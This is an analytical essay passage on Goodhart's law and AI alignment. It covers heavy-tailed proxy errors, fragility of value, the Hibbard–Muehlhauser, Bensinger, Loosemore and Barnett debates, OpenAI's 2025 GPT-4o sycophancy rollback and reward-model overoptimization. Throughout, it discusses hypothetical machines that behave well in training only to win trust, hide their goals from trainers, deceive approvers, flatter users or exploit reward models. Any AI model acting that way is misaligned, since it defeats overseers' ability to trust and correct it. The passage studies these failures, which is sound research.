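Squiggles fit Goodhart's law less neatly, because nobody used them to measure anything. The programmers measured good behaviour in training and took it as a sign of good goals. A machine that behaves well to gain their trust makes that measure useless, so this is an adversarial case of the law.

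### When errors have heavy tails

How far people can trust a score also depends on how large its errors get. Human height has light tails, so adding the tallest person in the world to a crowded room barely changes the average height, whereas wealth has heavy tails, so one billionaire can have nearly all the money in the room.

If we rank a million plans whose true quality lies between 0 and 1, and the errors in our ranking are small, the top plans will be good. If an occasional error reaches 1,000, the top plans will be those with enormous errors, and their true quality will be about the same as that of plans drawn at random. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the effect weak Goodhart when further selection is useless and strong Goodhart when it is harmful.

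They show that heavy-tailed errors can make the score and the goal pull in opposite directions among the top plans. A worthless plan needs a bigger error than a good plan to get over the same threshold. With the kind of heavy tail they study, called a power law, bigger errors also tend to overshoot by more. Write m for the threshold, g for a plan's true quality and β for how fast large errors become rare. The average score of the plans that pass is then

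m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

With m = 10 and β = 3.5, worthless plans that pass score about 16.7 on average, while perfect ones score 16. Choosing the highest-scoring plans among those that pass therefore favours the worse ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough warning from these results. If a score has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting more narrowly than about the top half may do harm. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. The warning is too strict when true quality also has heavy tails, because some high scores then belong to extraordinarily good plans. In one such example, selection starts to do harm only when people pick about one plan in four million.

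They also simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how easily users become addicted to what they have already seen. Across 100,000 possible algorithms, the designers' measure correlates at 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The algorithm that scores highest on the measure, at 61,099, yields a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available algorithm would yield 56,539. This is a toy model with parameters chosen to make a point, but the gap arises without any intelligence or scheming in the system.

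When companies train language models on human ratings, they often penalise a model for departing too far from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains why this penalty may not stop a model from exploiting errors in the reward model. Suppose a model behaves normally 9,999 times out of 10,000 and once gives an answer that the reward model mistakenly scores at a million. Its average score rises by about 100, although its behaviour has hardly changed. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, such answers are not rare enough in the original model for the penalty to prevent this.

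Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the same kind of training can produce arbitrarily high true value. They tested reward models and found mostly light tails. They also suggest that designers could prevent the failure by capping the reward.

Independence is a strong assumption, because machines often raise a score at the expense of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. When the goal and the error both follow the bell curve, the expected goal among plans that score above a high threshold m is about

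(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, people get about 0.8 units of the goal for each unit of score. As long as the goal varies more than the error, this ratio stays positive, so higher scores keep bringing better results.

In a second example, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest when the goal's value is lowest. Selection then drives the goal towards its minimum, and does so faster when the errors have lighter tails, the opposite of what the earlier results suggest. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the relative thickness of the tails as the main factor in whether selection helps, though it notes that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. The second example suggests that whether large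 errors coincide with low values of the goal matters at least as much.

In the simple-goal examples, the errors are largest where the outcome is worst. A smile recogniser makes small mistakes about ordinary people and very large ones about a galaxy filled with drawings of smiles and no people. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors have the thickest tails where the goal's value is lowest, and prove that the goal's expected value then falls without limit as selection continues.

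### Many small copies

Smiley faces, hedonium and squiggles all end up as vast numbers of tiny identical objects because the machine scores one point per item. If it has R units of resources and each item needs c units, it can make R/c items. It therefore scores highest by using the design that needs the fewest resources and still qualifies. Because it uses only that design, the items are all the same.

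Other scores lead to different results. Give a machine 100 grams of steel and three possible rules for scoring paperclips.

| Rule | 100 clips of 1 gram | 10,000 clips of 0.01 gram | One clip of 100 grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per clip | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |
| One point per gram | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Each clip scores its weight squared | 100 | 1 | 10,000 |

Only the first rule favours tiny clips, and the third favours a single giant one. The diamond machine would make large stones rather than small ones, because surface atoms don't count. A machine whose goal is one proof has no reason to copy it, except as a precaution.

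Tiny copies are therefore a reasonable guess about a machine that counts things, and a poor guess about maximisers in general.

### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (29 January 2009) that if a machine's goal included most of what people value, the result might still be worth almost nothing. He writes in *In Praise of Boredom* that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would remove most of the future's expected value. A civilisation without boredom might repeat its best moment for ever, and machines with no concern for consciousness might go on making brilliant discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He has also claimed that if someone had an exact thousand-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to alter it, the value of what a machine made from it would fall rapidly.

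In his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for an argument that would support such a general claim. The best he finds is a version of extremal failure. A slightly wrong goal and the right one may agree closely about familiar situations, but a superintelligence searches a far larger space, where the two may be unrelated. The future that ranks highest by the wrong goal would then be no better, by the right goal, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worthless to nearly everyone.

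This explains why the same mathematics can describe a harmless outcome in one setting and a terrible one in another. Kwa and colleagues' theorem shows that when the errors in a score are heavy-tailed, selecting for high scores brings true value back down to its average. For a chatbot, the average is its ordinary behaviour before further training, so "catastrophic" means only that the training achieved nothing. For a machine choosing among all physically possible futures, the average could be a cloud of dust. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes that earlier papers on Goodhart's law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, did not address which models would be informative about human extinction.

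In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) build a model that separates harmless failures from catastrophic ones. A robot that takes its actions from an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, harming no one. A superintelligent robot that takes its goal from an untrained network will do everything it can to reach some arbitrary arrangement of the world. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes. The danger comes from the second robot's competence, since the first knows just as little about what people want.

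They then calculate how much designers must tell the machine about their preferences to keep it above the threshold. If the machine knows how the world works and maximises a fixed score based only on outcomes, the designers need at least

(1/p) × D bits of information.

Here p is the machine's highest average chance of bringing about any particular outcome when it tries. D grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because designers can't know in advance which good outcomes will be possible, so they have to identify many alternatives.

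Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and arbitrary goals produce a value of about 0.001 by the paper's measure. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designers must supply at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be millions or billions of terabytes, reasoning that describing a single outcome might take terabytes. But D depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one in full. If one future in a thousand were good, about ten bits would be enough to pick one out. The theorem can't be used to show that good futures are extremely rare, because their rarity is one of its inputs.

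The theorem also assumes that a machine can't use the value of one outcome to infer the value of any other. Real preferences are much more regular than that, so a machine that learns that people hate being imprisoned in Paris can make a good guess about Rome. The paper's second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same value, but it still assumes that the machine can't use what it learns about one group to infer anything about another. A machine that could generalise across groups might need far less information.

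### Carlsmith's doubts

Carlsmith does not think the extremal argument proves that a machine's goal has to be exactly right. Someone who relies on it has to explain when and why two similar goals diverge. He also repeats Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples involve very particular kinds of small difference. Each example removes a whole value, such as boredom or consciousness, so the examples do not show that every small change is as bad.

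His main worry is that the argument applies to people as well, because their values also differ and the argument sets no limit on how small a fatal difference can be. The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track across the city and end in towns far apart. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most practical questions, but with unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it. Even among people who want hedonium, small disagreements about which pleasure is best could make each group's universe worthless to the others. Taken far enough, the argument implies that you shouldn't trust yourself after reading a book that slightly changed your mind.

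Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and he thinks many people would use such power far better than a paperclip maximiser would. If he is right, differences as large as those between people do not always destroy value, and the argument needs a limit. A defender might say that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended. A defender could instead argue that machines may differ from us far more than we differ from one another. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what training produces and doesn't follow from Goodhart's law.

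The boredom example is also open to doubt, because a machine might keep looking for new experiences even if its designers forgot to make it value them. Curiosity is useful to almost any agent that still has something to learn. But the machine would seek new experiences only as a means to its goals, and it could stop once further discoveries no longer helped.

The allocation of 100 units shows why the kind of mistake matters. Suppose the machine's score is √s + w√e, where w is the weight it gives to everything else, while true value is still √s + √e. The table gives the result when the machine maximises its score completely.

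| Weight on everything else (w) | Division the machine chooses | √s + √e (at best 14.1) | √(s × e) (at best 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 and 50 | 14.1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 80 and 20 | 13.4 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 99 and 1 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| 0 | 100 and 0 | 10 | 0 |

Getting the weight wrong by a factor of two loses 5 per cent of the possible value under the first formula and 20 per cent under the second. These losses matter, but they are far smaller than the loss from turning the universe into paperclips. Leaving out everything else is much worse, particularly under the second formula.

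A machine can still neglect a good that its score includes. The square roots mean that each extra unit of smiles adds less to the score than the one before, so the machine has a reason to keep some of everything else. Without them, a machine that maximised s + 0.5e would spend all 100 units on smiles. The score therefore has to reflect roughly how goods trade off as well as what they are. The example also assumes that the meaning of "everything else" is already settled. If the machine found an easily produced imitation of friendship that raised e, a good weight would not protect real friendship.

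### When moderate optimisation ends well

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. A machine given a poor score to maximise can still do better than the harmless robot on the floor, as long as something limits how hard it optimises. They model the limit by penalising the machine for departing from a set of safe starting policies. If some of these policies are better than others, even a little information can shift the machine towards the better ones. Taylor's quantilizer uses the same idea by choosing among plans that people might have proposed anyway.

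The result guarantees that a suitable score and limit exist, but not that anyone can find them. In the allocation of 100 units, a machine that maximises smiles does well if it stops at 50, but a designer who can't observe true value has no obvious way to know when to stop it. There is some margin for error, because any division that gives smiles between 10 and 90 units is at least as good as the starting point under either formula. Stopping at 70, for example, would still leave people better off.

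Moderate optimisation is therefore most likely to end well when the score covers most of what matters, gives less credit for each further gain, and is used in situations like those where people tested it. People also need to be able to notice what is being lost and change the score. A hospital that rewards doctors for shorter waiting times may see real improvements for a year or two and then find that doctors are rushing patients. It can then add a measure of recovery because it still controls how doctors are rewarded.

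Limiting how hard an AI optimises makes it somewhat less capable, as with a quantilizer, and one group's restraint doesn't stop others from building AIs that optimise harder. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky generally assumes that, without very active coordination, something will eventually optimise the future to an extreme. Evidence that mild optimisation works does little to reassure someone who shares this assumption.

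### The cases compared

The examples differ in what the target has to do with human welfare and in where the mistake occurs, so they need different remedies.

| Machine | Target's relation to welfare | Where the error enters | Could the outcome have value? | Remedy that addresses the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile machine that makes drawings | A symptom | The recogniser learns the wrong boundary | Almost none | Better examples and continued correction |
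| Smile machine that wires faces | A symptom | The designers choose smiles as the goal | Perhaps a little, if people can still enjoy anything | A different goal |
| Pleasure maximiser | A part, or the whole if hedonism is true | The goal omits other goods or defines pleasure wrongly | Yes, if the matter really feels pleasure | Adding the other goods and a sound account of pleasure |
| Paperclip factory | Useful in small numbers, otherwise unrelated | Someone gives a bad instruction | None | A better instruction or a limit |
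| Squiggle maximiser | Unrelated | Training produces the wrong goal | None | Better training, or ways to detect the goal |
| Theorem prover | Unrelated, though the proof may be useful | The goal ignores the cost of the search | The proof has some | A limit on resources |
| Maker of a million paperclips | Unrelated | The machine gains from endless checking | None beyond the paperclips | A penalty on effort, a deadline or a quantilizer |
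| Diamond maximiser | Unrelated, by design | The goal loses its meaning when the physics changes | Almost none | A way to carry goals into new models of the world |
| Reward maximiser | A measure of useful work | The machine values the signal itself | None in the signal | A goal that refers to the world, or a signal the machine can't control |

Some arguments seem stronger than they are because they move from one row to another. For example, someone might argue that a universe of squiggles would be worthless, that training will give powerful machines goals at least slightly different from ours, and that a powerful machine will therefore make a future just as worthless.

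The first step is about a goal unrelated to anything people value, while the second is about a goal that may include nearly all of it. Both machines maximise the wrong goal, but one that gives friendship half its proper weight may leave people with most of what they want. The conclusion follows only with a further premise, such as that training leaves out something essential, or that small differences become enormous when a superintelligence has new options. Either may be true, but the squiggle example is not evidence for it, because the squiggle maximiser never had a goal close to ours.

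## Whether an intelligent machine would know what was meant

Many people at first think these examples are contradictory. To turn a planet into paperclips, a machine would have to master chemistry, engineering and enough psychology to defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Such a machine could surely work out that the factory owner wanted only a few boxes of paperclips and did not want to die. Hibbard raised a version of this objection in 2006, when he asked how a machine could control a galaxy and still mistake a tiny drawing for a human face.

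The objection is that an intelligent machine would know what people meant and would therefore do it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, gives a reason to doubt that the machine would know. It rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity, and predicts that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious. A machine that is superb at engineering might therefore be a poor judge of what its owner wants. But a machine that understood people so badly would also find it hard to deceive them. Writers who fear simple-goal maximisers usually accept that the machine would know what people meant, but dispute that it would therefore do it.

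### Hibbard and Muehlhauser

Hibbard and Muehlhauser argued about this in a written dialogue between April and July 2012. Hibbard pointed out that people learn what others value by spending a long time close to them, and he expected more intelligent machines to do the same. He concluded that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence would be intelligent enough to learn human values.

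Muehlhauser generally agreed, but answered that "capability does not imply motivation". A swindler may understand a widow's values very well and use that understanding to take her money. A paperclip maximiser would likewise have a reason to learn human values, because knowing them would help it predict and manipulate people. Muehlhauser compared giving the first superintelligence the right goal to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

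When Muehlhauser brought up the Golem Genie, Hibbard replied that hedonistic utilitarianism, like any summary of human values a person could write, is inaccurate. Linguists had spent generations writing down the rules of language, but programs that learned statistically from real text worked better than programs that followed the rules. He expected the same to be true of values. The comparison has held up, since language models learned from text what nobody had managed to write down. But learning values this way improves only the machine's knowledge, unless its designers also connect what it learns to its utility function.

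Hibbard admitted that it is hard to turn one person's values into a utility function and to combine the values of many people. But he thought every reasonable person gives human extinction the lowest possible value, so any adequate solution to these problems would too. A machine with that utility function would not dismantle people for their atoms. Muehlhauser replied that many people think some fates are worse than death, and that some philosophers think painless extinction would be an improvement. The designers would also have to define "human".

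Giving extinction an extremely low value creates another problem. Suppose a free life for everyone scores 100, a safe life in confinement scores 90 and extinction scores minus one billion. The machine would confine everyone if that reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in a hundred million. Hibbard could answer that people value liberty, as he did when Muehlhauser mentioned "With Folded Hands", a story about robots with orders to guard people from harm. This is a fair answer, but it means the machine must also get the balance between survival and liberty roughly right.

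Hibbard worried more about a machine that understood its makers perfectly. He feared that AI would learn the values of its wealthy and powerful owners and dominate everyone else on their behalf.

### The genie knows, but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger, a writer at MIRI, answered the objection in his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He imagines asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values, with terrible results. A superintelligence would be smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody designed this one to hate him, so the remaining possibility is that it understands what he meant and does not care.

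The obvious way to make the machine care is to tell it to do what people mean. Bensinger replies that programmers would have to write this instruction too early. In his scenario, they write the goal of a fairly simple machine, which he calls a seed, and the seed then improves itself until it is superintelligent. The superintelligence could explain exactly what "do what we mean" requires, but the programmers have to put the instruction into code before the superintelligence exists.

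Programmers could tell the seed AI to replace its values with better ones once it is intelligent enough to find them. But they would have to give it some way to recognise better values, and a mistake in doing so would lead the superintelligence to the wrong ones. Bensinger says that if they could write code that made a machine care about their true intentions, they would already have solved the problem of building a safe AI.

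His argument assumes that programmers have to fix the machine's goal before any machine understands human language well enough to help.

### Loosemore's nanny

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thinks the examples fail on logical grounds alone. In an article that Bensinger quoted, he argued that a machine unable to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be too confused about the world to become powerful. His later paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), develops this into an argument about how the machine treats evidence.

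The nanny is a machine whose goal is to make people happy. It plans to put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. It knows that its reasoning is fallible. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities may be wrong, and limited resources force it to cut some searches short. Its programmers tell it that the plan results from an error and conflicts sharply with what they intended. If the nanny goes ahead anyway, it must be treating its conclusion as beyond doubt while knowing that its conclusions can be wrong.

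Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that no coherent intelligence could accept the contradiction, and that the nanny would probably notice it and redesign itself. In the 2014 abstract, he claims that the redesign would make the machine safe. In the LessWrong version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says only that it would be "(probably) safer".

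The main reply, from a commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, is that the nanny need not ignore any evidence. It would listen to the protests and conclude, correctly, that people do not want the drip and that the programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. It would carry on because the programmers had not given it the goal of doing what they intended. Similarly, a tax lawyer may know that legislators never meant to create a loophole and still use it.

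This reply works if the nanny's goal is a fixed formula, such as the amount of dopamine in human brains, and the drip really does score highest. But if the goal is to make people happy in the ordinary sense, everyone's horror is strong evidence that the drip fails to achieve it, and Loosemore would be right to call a machine that dismissed this evidence irrational. Another reader suggested that Loosemore was really describing "goal infallibility". A maximiser can doubt any of its beliefs, but it can't conclude that its goal is a mistake, because it judges everything by that goal.

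### Asking first

Loosemore also proposes "checking code", a component that compares the machine's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered something similar in 2011 and thought it an extremely good idea, but he warned that the easiest way for a machine to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might be to rewire their brains. Loosemore answers that a machine that has to ask before it acts would also have to ask before rewiring anyone's brain. In a longer version of the paper, published by IEET, he adds that Yudkowsky assumes efficiency outranks every other directive, and that designers could easily rank it much lower.

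Loosemore is right that a rule and a score work differently. If approval is worth 10 points and a galaxy of smiley faces is worth a million, a maximiser will give up approval to get the smiley faces. A rule against acting without approval forbids that trade, however many smiley faces it would produce.

The rule still needs careful wording. One critic imagined a machine that asks permission to build tiny robots that will increase human happiness. The programmers agree, and the machine uses the robots to take control of the programmers. It asks before acting and hides only the robots' purpose. A good rule would have to specify what the machine must disclose, and perhaps what counts as an honest answer to a question the programmers didn't think to ask. Loosemore replied that the critic had ignored the paper's account of how such a machine would be motivated.

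A reader of Loosemore's paper objected that the drip and the smiley faces were only illustrations, so a defence against each would not show that a machine was safe. The reader acknowledged that Loosemore also claimed that certain features of AI would tend to make it careful in general.

### Two kinds of machine

That broader claim is about how engineers will build intelligent machines. According to Loosemore, the frightening examples depend on a "canonical logical AI", which stores both its knowledge and its goal as explicit statements and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. He expects general intelligence to come from a different design, which he calls swarm relaxation, where huge numbers of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Someone planning a dinner party similarly balances her guests' diets, her budget and an old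 quarrel between two of the guests. No single consideration determines the plan, and a strong complaint from one guest can change it.

Loosemore observes that nobody has built a general intelligence of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion people are examples of the other kind. This is a good challenge to anyone who treats the explicit maximiser as the only possible design, and today's neural networks are closer to his second kind. But people are not very reassuring examples, since tyrants with ordinary human brains have carried out their plans despite the protests of millions. A neural network can also learn a bad goal that is not explicitly stated anywhere in it, as the video-game agent did when it learned to run past the coin.

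Loosemore's critics and defenders disagree about whether a machine would naturally check its goal against its knowledge. A critic pointed out that a machine will notice a conflict between the two only if something in its program compares them. A defender replied that separating the goal from the rest of the machine's knowledge takes extra work, and compared this to building a car whose wheels fall off at the press of a button. But designers who had given a machine a good goal would want that separation, because without it the machine might change its goal whenever its beliefs about the facts changed.

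### Barnett's argument from language models

Language models changed the debate because they learned to understand ordinary instructions before anyone had built a superintelligence. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, should make Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger more optimistic.

Barnett was writing about what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to find a function that judges how good any possible outcome is. He did not claim that they had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. A machine might understand human values and still not help solve this problem, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 gives its judgements openly when asked, and Barnett thought they were nearly as good as an average person's. Designers might soon be able to use a model's answers as the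 function. They would still have to build a machine that cared about maximising it, and he was uncertain how hard this would be.

His evidence that MIRI had expected more difficulty includes Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome happens. If you ask it to move your mother away from the centre of a burning building, it may throw her out instead of carrying her to safety. Adding a button to press if you regret the result doesn't help, because the device makes sure nobody presses it. A burning beam falls on you as you reach for the button.

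Barnett also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room after Mickey tells it to fill a cauldron. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron.

The timing matters for Bensinger's argument in particular. In 2010 someone told Yudkowsky that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and he replied that he would try to remember the line. If machines understand language years before they can control the Earth's destiny, programmers can use that understanding to help choose a goal, but they can't if the two abilities arrive almost together. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become so good with language so early, but he doesn't think this solves a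 major part of the alignment problem.

### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said he had always been writing about how to get human values into a machine's preferences, where the complexity of those values means there is more to install and more that can go wrong. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which are useful but don't solve the main problem. Barnett responded that he had explicitly rejected the claim Yudkowsky was answering.

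Another commenter restated Barnett's point in terms of information: human values take a great deal of information to describe, but the program "ask GPT what's good" is very short. A sceptic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. This is a little unfair to Barnett, because a stranger knows nothing about the machine's plan and is far too slow to judge every step of it, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and share its knowledge. But the sceptic was right that an adviser makes a machine safe only if the machine follows the advice and does not learn to fool the adviser.

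Soares doubted that ordinary moral questions test the right ability. It is much easier to see that you should call an ambulance when a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre than to identify a goal that would still be good if a superintelligence pursued it as far as possible. By Goodhart's law, a model that rates almost every plan accurately could still be a poor guide for a machine that searches a billion plans for the highest rating, because the search favours plans that the model has overrated.

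Barnett asked why Yudkowsky would rather enhance human intelligence than build an AI if human-level judgement is not good enough. Enhanced people would not start with superhuman moral judgement either. One commenter replied that a good neighbour might make a bad god-emperor, but that moral education would probably carry over better to enhanced humans than to machines. The commenter thus conceded part of Barnett's point. If a decent person with enhanced intelligence might be safe, the function doesn't have to be perfect, and the main worry is whether a machine would be as sincere as that person.

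MIRI's defenders expect learning to favour good beliefs over good preferences because reality "bites back" only against mistaken beliefs. A machine that misunderstands chemistry will make bad predictions, which training will correct, but a machine that doesn't care about people can be just as good at chemistry as one that does. A critic replied that training can penalise bad preferences too. If half of a model's training examples are about treating people well, it loses as much reward for cruelty as for bad chemistry, and later examples can correct finer mistakes, such as refusing to lie even to save someone's life.

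The critic is right that training can correct preferences that show up in behaviour, but not those of a machine that, like Ngo's squiggle maximiser, behaves well only as a strategy.

Better understanding does not necessarily make the right goal more likely than a wrong one either, because, as another commenter pointed out, a machine with a richer model of the world can describe every goal more briefly, including bad ones. Suppose each extra bit of description halves the chance that training produces a goal. If the good goal takes 1,010 bits to describe and a bad one takes 1,000, the bad one is about a thousand times as likely. If better understanding shortens the descriptions to 30 and 20 bits, the bad goal is still about a thousand times as likely. Barnett's argument would be stronger if understanding shortened the description of human values more than the descriptions of other goals. This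 may happen in a model that learns mainly from human writing, but nobody has measured it.

### The debate since 2023

A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording but stood by the argument. He restated it as a claim about action as well as understanding. Language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, he said, whereas many people around 2015 had expected AI to pursue a flawed goal to its literal extreme. He thought those fears were misguided as a description of current models. One reader, Vojta Kovarik, agreed that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but thought the question had always been whether powerful AI would care robustly, even under much stronger optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could build a model that, without extra filters, nobody could trick into breaking its rules.

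Two essays from 2025 moved the argument towards training methods and untested situations. Steven Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom 2* that language models get much of their human-like behaviour from imitating human text, and that a future AI that learned differently could be much harder to align. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith asked how developers could know that an AI that follows instructions when it has no chance to seize power would still follow them once it had one. If Byrnes is right, Barnett's evidence may not apply to the most important future AIs. Carlsmith's question arises even if those AIs are language models.

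In 2026, Marklund and colleagues calculated how much designers must tell a machine about their preferences, and their result is also relevant to Barnett's proposal. A language model already contains a great deal of such information, so the amount required may not be an obstacle by itself. But the information helps only if the model's judgements stay accurate for outcomes that no one has described.

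### The objection applied to the examples

The objection has little force against a goal that designers have fixed in code. The machine that tries to settle the Riemann hypothesis may know that the mathematicians would rather live than have a proof. Knowing this helps it predict what they will do, but doesn't change its utility function. The same is true of a smile machine with a hard-wired recogniser, a diamond maximiser with a chemical formula and a machine built to maximise its reward signal. Dewey's value learner is an exception, because it is programmed to treat evidence about what people want as evidence about its own goal.

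The objection damages the paperclip factory example most, because the owner gives his order in ordinary language. A machine that has learned to carry out orders as people mean them would make a sensible number of paperclips, or ask how many the owner needed. Anyone who tells the story about such a machine now has to explain why it would stop following the intended meaning, for example because its goals changed or because it got an opportunity that it never had in training.

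Goals learned from examples lie between these cases. If a learner already has separate concepts of smiling and of being happy, its trainers can show it miserable people smiling politely and contented people looking serious, and reward it for telling them apart. Such examples make Hibbard's hopes more reasonable than they were in 2001. Separating what is good for people from what they approve of is harder, because the labels come from the trainers' approval. If a trainer approves a report without noticing a serious mistake in it, the training rewards the machine for getting approval, even if the machine knows about the mistake and knows that the trainer would want to be told.

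The squiggle maximiser's goal never came from an instruction, so it did not misunderstand anyone. Understanding people could even help it hide that goal, because it would know which answers its trainers wanted. The outcome depends on when the machine came to understand people. Training could turn its understanding of what they wanted into a goal if it had not yet settled on goals of its own, but if it already wanted squiggles, the same training might teach it only how to seem helpful.

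## What trained AI systems show

Trained AI systems often get high scores in ways their designers did not want. Simple-goal maximisers would do this too, but the behaviour doesn't show that a system has a simple goal. A student who copies from her neighbour has exploited one exam. She would resemble a reward maximiser only if she wanted marks for their own sake, gave up everything else to get more of them and fought any change to the marking. A system can even exploit a score without wanting anything, because training or selection can favour whatever behaviour scores well.

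### Training on approval

The nearest real counterpart to a machine rewarded for smiles is a chatbot rewarded when users press a thumbs-up button. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, trained partly with this kind of reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

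OpenAI trains its chatbots on a mixture of reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This change and several others had each looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A made-up example shows how a change in the mixture can have this effect. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, even though the answers and the accuracy of both signals are the same as before.

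OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it also measured approval, through ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. The researchers in the tank story made a similar mistake when they tested their network on photographs taken in the same weather as the training set.

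OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hibbard had tried to guard against this in 2004 by weighting long-term happiness heavily. But users can rate an answer seconds after reading it, and developers would have to wait much longer to collect their opinions of how it affected their lives.

The episode supports the first part of the smiley-face story, in which a sign of satisfaction no longer matches what is good for people. It was a specification error, since OpenAI rewarded something it did not fully want. But approval was only one reward among several, and people noticed the result and reversed it within days. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o wanted approval. Training can strengthen a habit of flattery in a system that has no concept of a thumbs-up, as Turner argued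 about reward in general. OpenAI published no figures for how much the flattery increased, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

### Past the peak of a reward model

People can't rate every answer a language model writes during training, so developers often train a reward model to predict human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens as a language model is optimised harder against these predictions. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human raters with a reward model that had 6 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices.

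"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) took one reward model, a model that scores answers, as the standard of quality and trained other reward models to imitate it. It then optimised GPT-3 language models against the imitations in two ways and used the original to judge the results. Best-of-n has the language model write n answers and keeps the one that the imitation scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the imitation's score kept rising while the original's score rose and then fell.

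For best-of-n, the original's score R followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity de Blanc used to compare two models of a corridor. The constant α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly the imitation's errors eat into them. The score peaks at d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning the curve is R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

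The table shows the best-of-n curve for invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Original's score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing the best of 60,000 answers would give a worse result than choosing the best of 10. Gao, Schulman and Hilton settled on the formula after experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That prediction makes the formula more convincing than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards.

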